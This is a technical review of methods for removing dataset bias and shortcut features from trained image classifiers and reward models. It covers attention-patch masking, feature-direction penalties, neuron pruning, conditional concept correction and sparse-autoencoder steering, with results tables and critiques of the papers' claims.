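GBA deletes single features, chosen by the sign of a gradient. Several later methods also use attribute labels in training, but they suppress image patches, directions in feature space, whole neurons or individual weights instead. They still have to separate bias from class, which the first two methods below try to do with a bias model that is deliberately bad at predicting the class.

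### Patches that reveal gender but not hair colour

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and processes them in layers. In each layer it updates every patch using a weighted average of all the patches, and the attention weights set how much each one contributes. Qiang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness-aware Vision Transformer via Debiased Self-Attention*, used these weights to find the patches that give away a sensitive attribute, such as gender in a portrait. Their method, Debiased Self-Attention (DSA), first trains a bias-only transformer with the loss

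L_s − L_t

where L_s is the loss for predicting gender and L_t the loss for predicting the class, here whether the hair is grey. This is adversarial debiasing the other way round, because gradient reversal now removes the class from the features and leaves the attribute. If it works, the bias-only model cannot infer gender from hair, so it should not point at the hair when asked where gender is visible.

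Skewed data make this difficult too. In the running example, greyness alone predicts the animal with 95% accuracy, so a model that keeps greyness can't be bad at predicting the animal. The L_t term pushes greyness out of the features along with the antlers, while the L_s term pulls it back in.

DSA then scores each patch j in a layer by the total attention it receives,

t_j = Σ a_j

where the sum runs over all the patches that attend to j and over the layer's attention heads, which are parallel sets of weights. It selects the three patches with the highest totals, out of 196. Instead of blanking them, it adds a pattern that makes the bias-only model worse at predicting gender and better at predicting hair colour. The main transformer trains on the original and altered images, with a penalty for any difference between its attention weights on the two versions. DSA never checks whether the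 bias-only model was right about the image, so this is a kind of naive masking that relies on the model's blindness to the class.

The table shows results for hair colour on CelebA. The gap is the difference between men and women in the true positive rate, averaged with the difference in the false positive rate (a measure known as equalized odds):

| Version | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer | 90.25% | 0.276 |
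| Masking the patches with the most attention | 90.35% | 0.288 |
| DSA, one patch | 90.61% | 0.295 |
| DSA, three patches | 90.95% | 0.256 |
| DSA, five patches | 88.55% | 0.278 |
| DSA, three patches, no attention penalty | 89.91% | 0.293 |

Only the full method with three patches clearly narrows the gap, and the improvement is small. Without the attention penalty, training on altered images left a larger gap than plain training, so altering the right patches was not enough. Qiang and colleagues think that with five patches the method starts to alter the hair as well. They chose hair colour partly because hair overlaps little with the visible signs of gender. In a grey photograph of a deer, the grey can't be separated from the deer in this way because every patch is grey.

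On Waterbirds, DSA raised accuracy from 62.4% to 69.6% and narrowed the gap from 0.021 to 0.019. The gap was already tiny because the plain transformer had hardly learned the task. Its accuracy averaged over classes and backgrounds was 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

### A mask that covered the hair

Huang, Li and colleagues, in *Fair Facial Attribute Recognition via Group-Decoupled Vision Transformer with Mask-Guided Correlation Suppression* (2026), train their bias model with the same loss but select regions differently. They sort the attention scores in each layer, look for regions that score highly throughout the network, and mask those above a threshold. A second transformer then trains on a weighted sum of its own features and the masked ones. Its own features still include the masked regions, so the masking only weakens those regions relative to the rest of the image.

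They also tried leaving out the L_t term, so that the bias model learned only to predict gender. In their example portraits, the mask then covered the hair, which the main classifier needed. With the term restored, the mask moved mostly to other parts of the face. The portraits directly show the problem that Kurmi and colleagues inferred from accuracy curves, but there are too few of them to show how often it happens.

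The second transformer also has separate attention parameters for each combination of class and attribute. On CelebA hair colour, the equalized-odds gap falls from 0.276 for a plain transformer to 0.188 with these parameters, and to 0.117 with the masks as well. The first drop is hard to interpret because the plain transformer's figures match those Qiang and colleagues reported for a smaller network. The second drop comes from a fairer comparison, in which masking and the weighted sum remove over a third of the remaining gap. Accuracy rises from 91.7% to 92.3%.

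Huang and colleagues report 80.9% balanced accuracy on the face dataset BFFHQ, against 78.8% for DSA. But 78.8% is DSA's ordinary accuracy in the original DSA paper, where its balanced accuracy was 71.4%. Huang and colleagues' transformer also learns to predict the sensitive attribute, so a smaller gap doesn't mean that the features no longer encode gender.

### Penalising a direction

Patches can't separate a grey coat from the deer underneath it, but directions in feature space might. This is the idea behind Generalized Multi-Bias Mitigation (GMBM), the method in which Dwivedi and colleagues train a separate encoder for each bias attribute. In the first stage, the classifier receives

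h′ = h + Σ_j α_j b_j

where h is the main network's feature vector and the bias vector b_j is the output of encoder j. The weights α_j are positive and add up to 1, and they are larger for bias vectors that point in nearly the same direction as h. The classifier is supposed to learn which part of this mixture is bias and discount it.

In the second stage the classifier receives only h, and fine-tuning adds the penalty 0.01 Σ_j (g · l_j)², where g is the gradient of the class loss with respect to h. The part of b_j perpendicular to h is

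l_j = b_j − (h · b_j / |h|²) h

Suppose a feature vector has two numbers, the first for the animal and the second for greyness, and a grey deer has h = (2, 1) and a single bias vector b = (1, 3). Then h · b = 5 and |h|² = 5, so l = (1, 3) − (2, 1) = (−1, 2). If g = (−0.2, −0.3), more of either feature would lower the loss, and greyness would lower it faster. The product g · l is 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, so the penalty is 0.01 × (−0.4)² = 0.0016. If training changes g to (−0.2, −0.1), the product and the penalty are both zero.

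### How invariant the classifier becomes

The penalty can be zero while the loss still depends on the bias, which refutes Dwivedi and colleagues' claim that the penalty enforces "provable invariance" to all known biases. In the example, the penalty is zero when g is (−0.2, −0.1), but a small step along the bias vector b changes the loss at a rate of g · b = −0.5, so more greyness still lowers the loss. The penalty does not cover the part of b that lies along h, which is large here because the cosine of the angle between b and h is 0.71.

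If h and b were perpendicular, l would equal b and the objection would disappear. Dwivedi and colleagues report measured cosines that average between 0.48 and 0.70 on coloured digits, although the supplement states that the cosines are already near zero when the first stage ends. The supplement also contains a proof that the first stage makes h and b perpendicular on average, but the proof has a gap. It starts from a point where the gradient with respect to h′ is zero, and at that point the equation it relies on holds for every h, perpendicular to b or not.

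Perpendicular vectors still wouldn't guarantee invariance. The gradient of the loss shrinks as the classifier becomes confident, so a grey deer that it labels "deer" with 99.9% probability incurs almost no penalty, even if the classifier relies only on greyness. A gradient also describes only the effect of tiny changes, and turning a grey deer into a coloured one is a large change. And because the penalty has a weight of 0.01, training can leave some of it in place if that lowers the class loss.

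On digits with 99% skew, Dwivedi and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the features of digits in different colours. It averaged 0.67 both for a plain network and after the first stage, and 0.77 after the second. The network's features therefore seem to depend less on colour after the second stage, which is useful but much weaker than invariance.

The three datasets have two bias attributes each. In the digits, the colours of the digit and of its background both go with the label. In CelebA the class is gender, with lipstick and heavy makeup as the bias attributes. In COCO the class is again gender, and the bias attributes are sports equipment and kitchen objects. BAdd is the strongest earlier method in the comparison:

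| Test | Plain | BAdd | GMBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 90% skew, unbiased test set | 82.5% | 95.6% | 96.1% |
| Digits, 95% skew, unbiased test set | 57.9% | 89.0% | 91.5% |
| Digits, 99% skew, unbiased test set | 25.5% | 69.5% | 74.6% |
| CelebA, lipstick, conflicting images | 89.1% | 93.0% | 94.5% |
| CelebA, makeup, conflicting images | 84.7% | 91.0% | 92.0% |
| COCO, sports, conflicting images | 64.6% | 77.8% | 83.9% |
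| COCO, kitchen, conflicting images | 67.4% | 83.1% | 83.4% |

Most of the improvement over plain training comes from the first stage. Its accuracies in the supplement's ablation are identical to BAdd's, so the two sets of figures may describe the same experiment. A separate test of fine-tuning on the digits includes a run with the penalty weights set to zero, which is ordinary fine-tuning. That run reached 96.0%, 91.3% and 70.7% accuracy at 90%, 95% and 99% skew. The gradient penalty therefore adds at most 0.2 points at 90% and 95%. At 99% it seems to add four points, but another table in the supplement lists 70.9% for GMBM with gradient suppression, which would make the gain only 0.2 points.

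Dwivedi and colleagues acknowledge that gender remains partly entangled with makeup on CelebA. Their measure of how much a classifier exaggerates the link between the class and the bias attributes fell only from 0.37 to 0.35 on that dataset, compared with a fall from 0.84 to 0.10 on COCO.

### Pruning neurons from a frozen network

*Bias In, Bias Out?* investigates whether a biased network already contains a less biased one that could be obtained by removing the right neurons. Its method, BISE, leaves all the original weights unchanged, whereas GMBM retrains the feature extractor. BISE gives each neuron or image filter i a number mᵢ, which starts at zero. The neuron or filter's output passes through if mᵢ ≥ 0 and becomes zero otherwise. In one small network, 240 of these numbers control 531,210 weights. The resulting mask is the same for every image, in training and in use, whereas some methods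 that suppress features at inference choose what to suppress for each input.

A switch between 0 and 1 has no useful gradient, so BISE treats it as a smooth function in the backward pass. It learns the mask by minimising

L_r + γ I(b̂; b)

L_r is the class loss with the groups reweighted. For two classes and 95% skew, each aligned image has a weight of 0.53 and each conflicting image a weight of 10, so 950 grey deer and 50 coloured deer have the same total weight. The second term uses an auxiliary classifier that outputs b̂, a prediction of the bias attribute b. The mutual information I(b̂; b) measures how much b̂ reveals about b. In the experiments, γ is 1. The auxiliary classifier learns to predict b, while the mask learns to make those predictions uninformative.

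The theory behind the penalty is that

I(b̂; b) ≥ I(ŷ; b)

where ŷ is the main network's class prediction. Lowering the left side would then limit how much the class predictions can depend on the attribute. The inequality holds if the auxiliary classifier is perfect, which, according to the supplement, "cannot be always ensured". In fact, the method works against this condition. The mask lowers the penalty by making the auxiliary classifier fail, and once it fails, the guarantee no longer applies. Its predictions could be useless while the main classifier still relied on colour information that it had missed, much as Elazar and Goldberg's adversaries missed information about race.

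On skewed data, this penalty would also punish an accurate classifier, as standard adversarial debiasing does. *Bias In, Bias Out?* proposes to avoid this by computing the mutual information only on bias-conflicting images. This removes most of the link between class and colour when there are ten colours, but reverses the link when there are two, because every conflicting deer is coloured and every conflicting horse is grey. Antlers would then predict the colour perfectly, so the penalty would favour pruning the features that detect them.

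In practice, adding the penalty to reweighting hardly changes accuracy. On BiasedMNIST, a set of digits with coloured backgrounds, a plain network was 88.9% accurate at 99% skew. A mask trained with reweighting alone reached 96.0%, one trained with the penalty alone reached 91.1%, and one trained with both reached 96.1%. The penalty mainly made BISE prune slightly more of the network. Pruning random filters, or those with the smallest weights, never raised accuracy above the plain network's, so the choice of neurons matters, and that choice depends mostly on the reweighted class loss and little on the bias predictor.

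The last column shows what happened when the researchers went on to train the remaining weights with the reweighted loss:

| Dataset | Skew | Plain | BISE | BISE, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiasedMNIST | 99% | 88.9% | 96.1% | 98.1% |
| BiasedMNIST | 99.7% | 66.1% | 90.8% | 95.9% |
| BiasedMNIST | 99.9% | 10.0% | 15.7% | 60.5% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 95% | 47.2% | 55.4% | 57.2% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 99% | 26.9% | 23.1% | 42.4% |
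| CelebA, hair colour | natural | 76.5% | 89.7% | 91.8% |

BISE can keep only what the network has already learned. At 99.9% skew, the plain network's accuracy is at chance, and an older pruning method with access to unbiased data reached only 19.9% accuracy, so the network probably contained no good subnetwork. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 at 99% skew, pruning lowered average accuracy, with a spread of 11 points between runs.

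Some of the results also depend on validation data. On a dataset of online comments, worst-group accuracy at detecting toxicity rose from 59.6% to 80.4% when the researchers chose the mask with a validation set, but only to 67.9% when they used the mask from the end of training. Missing attribute labels lowered accuracy less. On CelebA, accuracy was still 87.5% when they replaced the labels with predictions from a classifier trained for one epoch.

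### Changing shared weights less

Removing a neuron also removes any class information it carries. Yan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SWiFT*, work with individual weights and change each by a different amount. For every weight they compute two kinds of importance, using the average squared gradient on a small dataset. One, I_l, comes from the class loss. The other, I_b, comes from a measure of how differently the network treats two groups of patients. After scaling both to between 0 and 1 within each layer, they multiply the weight's gradient during fine-tuning by

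M = tanh(I_b / I_l)

which lies between 0 and 1. A weight with I_b = 0.8 and I_l = 0.1 gets M = 1.00, and the reverse gives 0.12. If both are 0.8, M is 0.76, so a weight that matters equally for bias and diagnosis still changes at three quarters of the full rate. M is also 0.76 when both are 0.01, because only the ratio counts.

The method first fine-tunes the feature extractor, mainly to reduce the difference between groups. It then sets the last layer's most bias-related weights to zero and retrains that layer, mainly for accuracy. This takes a tenth as many epochs and at most a quarter as much data as the original training, but the data must have attribute labels and equal numbers of examples from each group.

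In one experiment, they trained a network to detect melanoma and tested it on another collection of photographs, comparing light and dark skin:

| Version | AUROC | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|
| Before debiasing | 0.586 | 0.159 |
| Random values of M | 0.615 | 0.128 |
| M rounded to 0 or 1 | 0.622 | 0.102 |
| SWiFT | 0.668 | 0.096 |

Random values of M provide about a third of the gain in AUROC and half of the reduction in the gap, so much of the benefit comes from the fine-tuning itself. Choosing M by importance improves both further, but an AUROC of 0.668 is still poor for a diagnostic tool.

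Two pruning methods reached 0.560 and 0.589 in the same test, and Yan and colleagues conclude that pruning often destroys information needed for diagnosis. BISE's better results may be due to keeping the neurons that help accuracy on reweighted data, while the pruning methods here score parameters by their importance or their contribution to bias.

On chest X-rays, the gap between older and younger patients fell from 0.051 to 0.025 with one network and from 0.048 to 0.042 with another, and AUROC barely changed. The mask may have contributed little to this, because these experiments used the optimiser Adam, which divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's gradients. Multiplying all of a weight's gradients by the same mask value M therefore makes little difference, unless the mask acts after Adam computes the step.

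### Restoring a suppressed feature

A smaller gap doesn't show whether a network has lost the bias feature or just stopped using it in its output. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri studied this difference in *Hidden, Not Deleted* (2026), using a network small enough to trace completely. The network compresses 16 input features into four numbers and then reconstructs them, so the features have to share a four-dimensional space. In the main experiment, two of the features, A and B, point in exactly opposite directions in that space.

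The researchers wanted the network to stop outputting B but still output A. Deleting B's direction with LEACE raised the error on A from 0.020 to 0.044, because A lies on the same line. They then left the four numbers unchanged and trained only the output stage, with a penalty on B's output. The error on A didn't change, and B's output stopped responding to B. Across 100 networks, the AUROC for detecting B from that output was 0.505, close to chance.

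B's output is a score plus a constant, with negative totals set to zero. (The constant is called a bias, but it is unrelated to bias in the data.) Suppose the score is 0.5 when B is present and 0 when it is absent. With a constant of −0.1, the outputs are 0.4 and 0. If training lowers the constant to −0.8, both outputs are zero, although the score still differs between the two cases. Samanta and colleagues restored only the constant, to its value before suppression. AUROC rose to 0.815, compared with 0.853 before suppression in a smaller set of 30 networks. At a false alarm rate of about 1%, the restored output detected 35.5% of the cases where B was present.

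Replacing the negative totals with their absolute values made B's output larger but lowered AUROC to 0.159, because the response to A was stronger than the response to B. So a larger output doesn't prove that the feature has come back.

Restoring the constant failed when training could change earlier parts of the network. With a trainable layer in between, AUROC reached only 0.538, compared with 0.787 before suppression. When the encoder that produces the four numbers could learn at the same rate as the output stage, AUROC was 0.501. B's contribution to those numbers had shrunk to about a hundredth of its original size, and a linear probe could barely detect B. A more flexible probe still reached 0.72, down from 0.93, but adding a little random noise reduced its score to chance.

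Training the other outputs was enough to shrink B's contribution. After the first round of suppression, Samanta and colleagues trained only the other 15 outputs, with no loss on B, and B's contribution shrank just as much. When they set B to zero in the input during this training, its encoder weights didn't change. They argue that B disturbs the other outputs without helping to predict them, so training them well means weakening B. This argument requires B to be independent of the other features, so it doesn't apply to a bias attribute in skewed data. Greyness, for example, helps to predict "deer", so ordinary training can reward the network for keeping it.

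## Correcting a trained model only when a condition is met, 2024 to 2026

BISE's mask is the same for every image, and learning it takes a training run. Other methods leave a trained network's weights unchanged and edit its features while it processes each new input. This helps when a model is too expensive to retrain or its training data are no longer available, and it lets the edit depend on the input. Correcting every image can damage features that the classifier needs, but a method that corrects only some images may miss those where the classifier relies on the shortcut.

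### Estimating a direction for the bias

These methods assume that a network represents a property such as greyness by a *concept direction*, the direction in feature space in which an image's features move when the image gains the property. The older way to find this direction is to train a linear classifier to separate images with the property from images without it, and use the classifier's weights as the direction. A simpler way is to subtract the average features of images without the property from the average features of images with it.

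The weights of a classifier trained to detect greyness and the difference between the average features of grey and colour photographs can point in very different directions. Suppose greyness raises the first of two features by 1, while bright lighting, equally common in grey and colour photographs, raises both features by the same amount. The classifier can cancel out the lighting by subtracting the second feature from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). But turning a photograph grey changes only the first feature, so the direction to remove is (1, 0), which the difference of averages gives.

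In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) compared both estimates with the real change in features, using artificial images they rendered with and without a green box. In a ResNet-18 network, the cosine similarity with that change, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.82 for the difference of averages and 0.10 for the classifier's weights. When they estimated the directions from ordinary training images instead of matched pairs, the similarities fell to 0.56 and 0.04.

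An accurate linear classifier does not necessarily give a good direction. *Probing the Probes* (2025) shows that such classifiers often rely heavily on features that are merely correlated with the concept they detect. Skewed data also distort the difference of averages, as they do with LEACE, so the usual precaution is to compare images within one class, such as grey deer with coloured deer.

### Moving every image to the clean average

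Anders and colleagues introduced P-ClArC (Projective Class Artifact Compensation) in 2022. An *artifact* here is a bias attribute that some images have and others lack, such as a watermark. Let v be the concept direction, scaled to length 1, and let z be the average features of clean images, which lack the artifact. P-ClArC replaces the features f with

f′ = f − (v · (f − z)) v

The dot product measures how far the image is from the clean average along v, and the formula removes that distance. Anything perpendicular to v stays the same. INLP sets the component along its direction to zero, whereas P-ClArC sets it to a value typical of clean images, which the later layers can already handle.

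For the deer and horses, let the first feature be the animal, 2 for deer and −2 for horses, and let the second be 1 for grey images and 0 for coloured ones. A biased classifier computes animal + 3 × grey and outputs "deer" if the score is positive. Take z = (2, 0), the average coloured deer. The table gives the scores before correction, after P-ClArC with the exact direction (0, 1), and after P-ClArC with a tilted estimate, (0.6, 0.8):

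| Image | Features | Before | Exact direction | Tilted direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey deer | (2, 1) | 5 | 2 | 2.6 |
| Coloured deer | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Coloured horse | (−2, 0) | −2 | −2 | 5.2 |
| Grey horse | (−2, 1) | 1 | −2 | 5.8 |

Before correction, the classifier gets only the grey horse wrong. With the exact direction, the grey horse moves to (−2, 0) and all four predictions are right. With the tilted direction, it moves to (−1.04, 2.28) and the classifier still labels it "deer". The coloured horse, which had no artifact and needed no correction, moves to (−0.56, 1.92) and is now also labelled "deer". The tilted estimate has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the true direction, about the same as the best estimate for the green box.

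Bareeva and colleagues found that clean images differ in their values along v, which means P-ClArC can harm them. In their ResNet-18 network, clean bird images of one class had high values along the green-box direction. In a network that diagnosed skin lesions, the direction for light reflections also responded to pale skin and white patches, which may matter for the diagnosis. P-ClArC can therefore damage class features, as Kumar and colleagues' theory predicts for INLP.

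Training the later layers after the projection may reduce the harm. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) did this on nine versions of five datasets, most of them with 800 training images and only eight in each rare group. They kept the earlier layers frozen because the network could otherwise learn to represent the artifact along a new direction. Accuracy averaged over the groups rose on all nine. It rose from 51.1% to 78.6% on synthetic squares with a misleading background brightness, but only from 72.7% to 74.4% on blond hair with gender as the bias attribute. They didn't test the same fine-tuning without the projection, so some of the gain may come from the extra training.

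### Choosing which images to correct

Bareeva and colleagues kept the whole network frozen and limited the correction to certain images. Their method, R-ClArC (Reactive ClArC), first runs the network as usual and checks a condition. If the image meets it, the method applies P-ClArC and recomputes the later layers. Otherwise the original prediction stands. They tested three versions of this *mask condition*:

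- Class condition: the network predicts a class that is linked to the artifact.
- Artifact condition: a linear detector finds the artifact in the image's features.
- Both conditions at once.

The class condition is useful when a feature misleads the network about one class but is valid evidence for another. The paper's example is a network that recognises horses partly by the hurdles they jump over. The direction for hurdles overlaps with the one for stripes, so suppressing the hurdle direction for every image makes zebras harder to recognise. A class condition avoids this by skipping the correction when the network predicts "zebra".

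With the tilted direction in the table, either condition would prevent the coloured horse from being misclassified, because the network predicts "horse" and the image isn't grey. The grey horse would meet both conditions and still be classified as a "deer". A condition limits how many images a bad direction can affect, but doesn't improve the direction.

For one experiment, Bareeva and colleagues used FunnyBirds, a collection of computer-generated birds. They trained networks to recognise ten kinds of bird, and placed up to ten telltale objects in the background of half the training images of the first kind. For another, they used ISIC2019, a collection of 25,331 photographs of skin lesions in which band-aids, skin markings and reflections go with particular diagnoses. The table shows accuracy on clean images:

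| Test and network | Before | Every image | Class condition | Artifact condition | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FunnyBirds, ResNet-18 | 93.3% | 3.6% | 93.3% | 92.6% | 93.3% |
| FunnyBirds, VGG16 | 91.8% | 4.6% | 91.8% | 87.6% | 91.8% |
| FunnyBirds, EfficientNet-B0 | 86.6% | 10.7% | 83.4% | 82.9% | 83.4% |
| ISIC2019, ResNet-18 | 83.3% | 61.0% | 83.3% | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| ISIC2019, VGG16 | 79.5% | 63.8% | 78.2% | 79.2% | 79.2% |
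| ISIC2019, EfficientNet-B0 | 85.3% | 51.5% | 78.6% | 83.5% | 84.4% |

Correcting every image worked very badly on FunnyBirds, where P-ClArC removed ten directions at once. On ISIC2019, EfficientNet-B0 had an accuracy of 51.5% but an F1 score of only 8.5%. If the F1 score is an average over the eight diagnoses, a network that gave every image the most common diagnosis would get the same two figures.

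The conditions prevented almost all of this damage. The class condition on FunnyBirds does so almost automatically, because only predictions of the first kind of bird trigger a correction. About nine in ten clean images therefore keep their original prediction, however bad the correction is.

### Whether the correction removes the shortcut

A network that is never corrected keeps its accuracy on clean images, so the conditional method also has to work on images with the artifact. The ten-object test can't show this well, because the objects appear only with the first kind of bird, where the shortcut gives the right answer. Bareeva and colleagues instead used heat maps to measure how much of the network's evidence came from the objects. In ResNet-18, that share fell from 5.2% to 3.8%, whether the correction was constant or used both conditions. In EfficientNet-B0, using both conditions reduced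 accuracy on the images with objects from 97.0% to 1.5%, so the correction still severely damaged accuracy where it was applied.

A second FunnyBirds experiment is a better test. It used two kinds of bird, and a third of the training images of the first kind contained the green box and were mislabeled as the second. The networks learned to predict the second kind whenever the box was present. In ResNet-18, using both conditions raised accuracy on images with the box from 12.1% to 97.0%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 98.8% to 97.6%. The class condition alone left clean accuracy at 40.1%, the same as constant correction, because every clean bird of the second kind met the condition and many were then misclassified as the first.

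The other two networks kept relying on the shortcut. With both conditions, accuracy on images with the box stayed at 27.3% in VGG16 and 6.1% in EfficientNet-B0, and constant correction lowered both figures. A single direction evidently didn't capture everything these networks had learned about the box.

### When the condition fails to trigger

To test the opposite risk, Bareeva and colleagues pasted a reflection onto every ISIC2019 test image, so that every image contained the artifact:

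| Network | Before | Every image | Class condition | Artifact condition | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.1% | 45.1% | 59.5% | 46.2% | 50.3% |
| VGG16 | 20.1% | 56.8% | 47.7% | 27.6% | 27.4% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 57.9% | 51.7% | 65.7% | 59.8% | 63.0% |

In VGG16, constant correction recovered 36.7 points of accuracy, while the version with both conditions recovered only 7.3. The detector seems to cause the shortfall, since the class condition alone recovered 27.6 points. The heat maps show the same pattern, with the reflection's share of the evidence falling from 46.3% to 21.1% with constant correction but only to 38.7% with both conditions.

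This detector was 93.4% accurate on held-out images, but the data had up to five images without a reflection for each image with one. At five to one, a detector that never found a reflection would be 83% accurate, and one with 93.4% accuracy could still miss 40% of the reflections. The share of reflections that the detector finds would be more useful than its overall accuracy.

The best version depends on how common the artifact is when the network is in use. Combining VGG16's results on clean and altered images gives rough thresholds. Leaving the network uncorrected gives the highest accuracy if fewer than about 4% of images have a reflection. The artifact condition is narrowly best between about 4% and 5%, the class condition from there to about 61%, and constant correction above that. When every image has a reflection, constant correction has the highest accuracy, at 56.8%, but this is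 only about five points better than always naming the most common diagnosis, and its F1 score is 24.3%, against 32.1% for the class condition.

### Two ways to be wrong about the bias

A detector's mistake at inference does less damage than a bias predictor's mistake in training, but is harder to notice. If the detector misses an artifact, the classifier makes the same prediction it would have made without the correction method. If it detects an artifact that isn't there, the correction may make the prediction for that one image worse. A mistake in training changes the weights used for every later image, and with naive masking those changes can reinforce the shortcut. GBA's correctness rule uses attribute labels to identify the bias predictor's mistakes, but a new photograph doesn't have these labels.

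Both models can also make mistakes for the same reason. A detector trained on the skewed animals could infer "grey" from antlers. It would then miss the grey horses, which most need correcting, and wrongly flag coloured deer. Bareeva and colleagues trained their detectors on real artifact images, which come disproportionately from certain diagnoses, so the detectors may have learned to use the diagnosis as a clue to the artifact. That could explain why the VGG16 detector missed so many reflections pasted onto other kinds of lesion, though nobody has tested this.

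A conditional correction also did better than a constant one in language models. *FairSteer* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) used a linear detector to predict from a model's features whether it was about to give a stereotyped answer, and if so added a fixed vector to those features. The vector was the average difference in features between prompts ending in a stereotyped answer and the same prompts ending in "not enough information". On BBQ, a set of questions about social groups, Llama-3 8B was 71.0% accurate without correction, 62.2% when the vector was always added and 90.2% when it was added only if the detector predicted a stereotyped answer. Always adding the vector may push the model towards "not enough information" even when the question contains the answer.

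Accuracy on new questions would probably be lower than 90.2%, because the detector trained on about four fifths of BBQ. On UNQOVER, a set of questions the detector had not trained on, accuracy still rose from 20.8% to 58.0%.

### Finding the concept from the network's mistakes

P-ClArC and R-ClArC require someone to name the artifact and label examples of it. The method in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* looks for biased concepts in a frozen network using only class labels on a separate set of images. It first cuts the images that the network assigns to one class, such as waterbirds, into pieces and expresses each piece's features as a weighted sum of about ten concepts. The weights are zero or positive, so a concept is either active or absent.

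It then takes the network's mistakes and asks which concepts would have to change to correct them. For each misclassified image, it moves the features f one step in the direction that lowers the class loss,

f′ = f − d ∇L

where d is the step size, and leaves the network's weights alone. A waterbird that the network missed still has the features of a waterbird, so what it lacks is probably the water, and the step should add it. A landbird that the network mistook for a waterbird probably has water behind it, which the step should remove.

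A concept's bias score is the average of how much more often the concept is active among the missed waterbirds after the step and how much less often it is active among the false ones. Suppose that a "sea" concept goes from being active in 10% of the missed birds to 80%, and from 90% of the false ones to 30%. Its score is (0.7 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.65. The method suppresses every concept that scores above 0.55 by subtracting it from an image's features, then rescales the features to their original length. It therefore changes an image's features only if at least one of those concepts is present.

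The reasoning depends on why the network makes mistakes. If it missed a waterbird because reeds hid the beak, the step might add the beak, and the method would count the beak, a class feature, as biased.

The paper includes a control that suppresses the same number of concepts at random. These are the worst-group accuracies:

| Dataset | Before | Highest-scoring concepts | Random concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
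| Waterbirds | 45.9% | 63.8% | 43.7% |
| CelebA, hair colour | 43.4% | 53.8% | 45.4% |
| Colored MNIST, same skew in the separate images | 31.2% | 23.0% | 11.1% |
| Colored MNIST, no skew in the separate images | 31.2% | 15.0% | 4.6% |
| Colored MNIST, different colours linked to the digits | 31.2% | 30.4% | 19.1% |

On Waterbirds, the 17.9-point gain clearly depends on choosing the right concepts, which mostly show vegetation or open water. The CelebA result is less certain because the results of random suppression varied by 17.9 points between runs. The CelebA concepts also correlate only weakly with gender, and one seems to represent hair length and shape.

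On Colored MNIST, the method lowered worst-group accuracy in all three tests, probably because the concepts mix colour with digit shape. Random suppression lowered it more. The method also did harm in a network with no shortcut to remove, trained on images whose colours were unrelated to the digit. It still found one or two concepts to suppress on average, and worst-group accuracy fell from 88.3% to 82.4% or 75.5%, depending on which separate images were used. Users therefore can't assume the correction is safe if they don't know whether a network is biased.

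### Format bias in reward models

Reward models score a language model's answers, and developers use the scores to train the language model. Reward models can have a *format bias*, giving higher scores to answers with headings, bold text and lists regardless of content. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) suppressed this bias in six reward models without retraining them. They generated 500 pairs of identically worded answers, one formatted and one not, so that content could not affect the comparison.

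SteerRM then uses sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's features as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary, here with 131,072 entries per layer. It looks for entries that are more active in the formatted answers, by a similar amount in every pair. Most of these were in the first few layers, and many responded to the symbols that mark bold text or headings. SteerRM sets the ten best matches to zero and converts the result back into ordinary features.

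For comparison, Sun and colleagues also tried direct suppression, which subtracts the average difference between formatted and plain answers from the features in each layer. They tested both on RM-Bench, where a reward model has to prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one. The correct answer has the better formatting in the easy part, the incorrect one has it in the hard part, and both have the same formatting in the normal part. Averaged over the six models, the accuracies were:

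| Method | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 88.1% | 74.2% | 46.2% | 69.5% |
| Direct suppression | 41.7% | 52.1% | 60.8% | 51.5% |
| SteerRM | 83.0% | 73.1% | 53.5% | 69.9% |

Direct suppression reduced overall accuracy to nearly 50%, the level of random guessing. It reversed the bias in two of the models. One model's accuracy fell from 88.9% to 20.8% on easy pairs and rose from 47.3% to 81.5% on hard ones, so it strongly favored plain answers. SteerRM kept overall accuracy steady and improved accuracy on hard pairs by 7.3 points. The difference between easy and hard pairs shrank only from 41.9 to 29.5 points, so much of the bias remained.

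Sun and colleagues' comparison does not fully support their conclusion that debiasing requires splitting the features into sparse entries. Direct suppression subtracts the same vector from every answer, including plain ones with no formatting to remove, and repeats this at each layer. Setting a sparse entry to zero changes nothing where the entry is already inactive, so SteerRM may do better partly because it leaves plain text alone. P-ClArC, which adjusts the size of the correction to each input, or direct suppression with a detector would have been a closer comparison.

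The suppressed entries also have to suit the model. Sun and colleagues identified entries in one reward model and suppressed the same entries in another, Tulu. Tulu's accuracy rose from 33.9% to 62.3% on hard pairs but fell from 91.9% to 54.2% on easy pairs, and its overall accuracy fell from 66.5% to 60.0%. Suppressing entries chosen for Tulu itself had raised overall accuracy to 68.1%.
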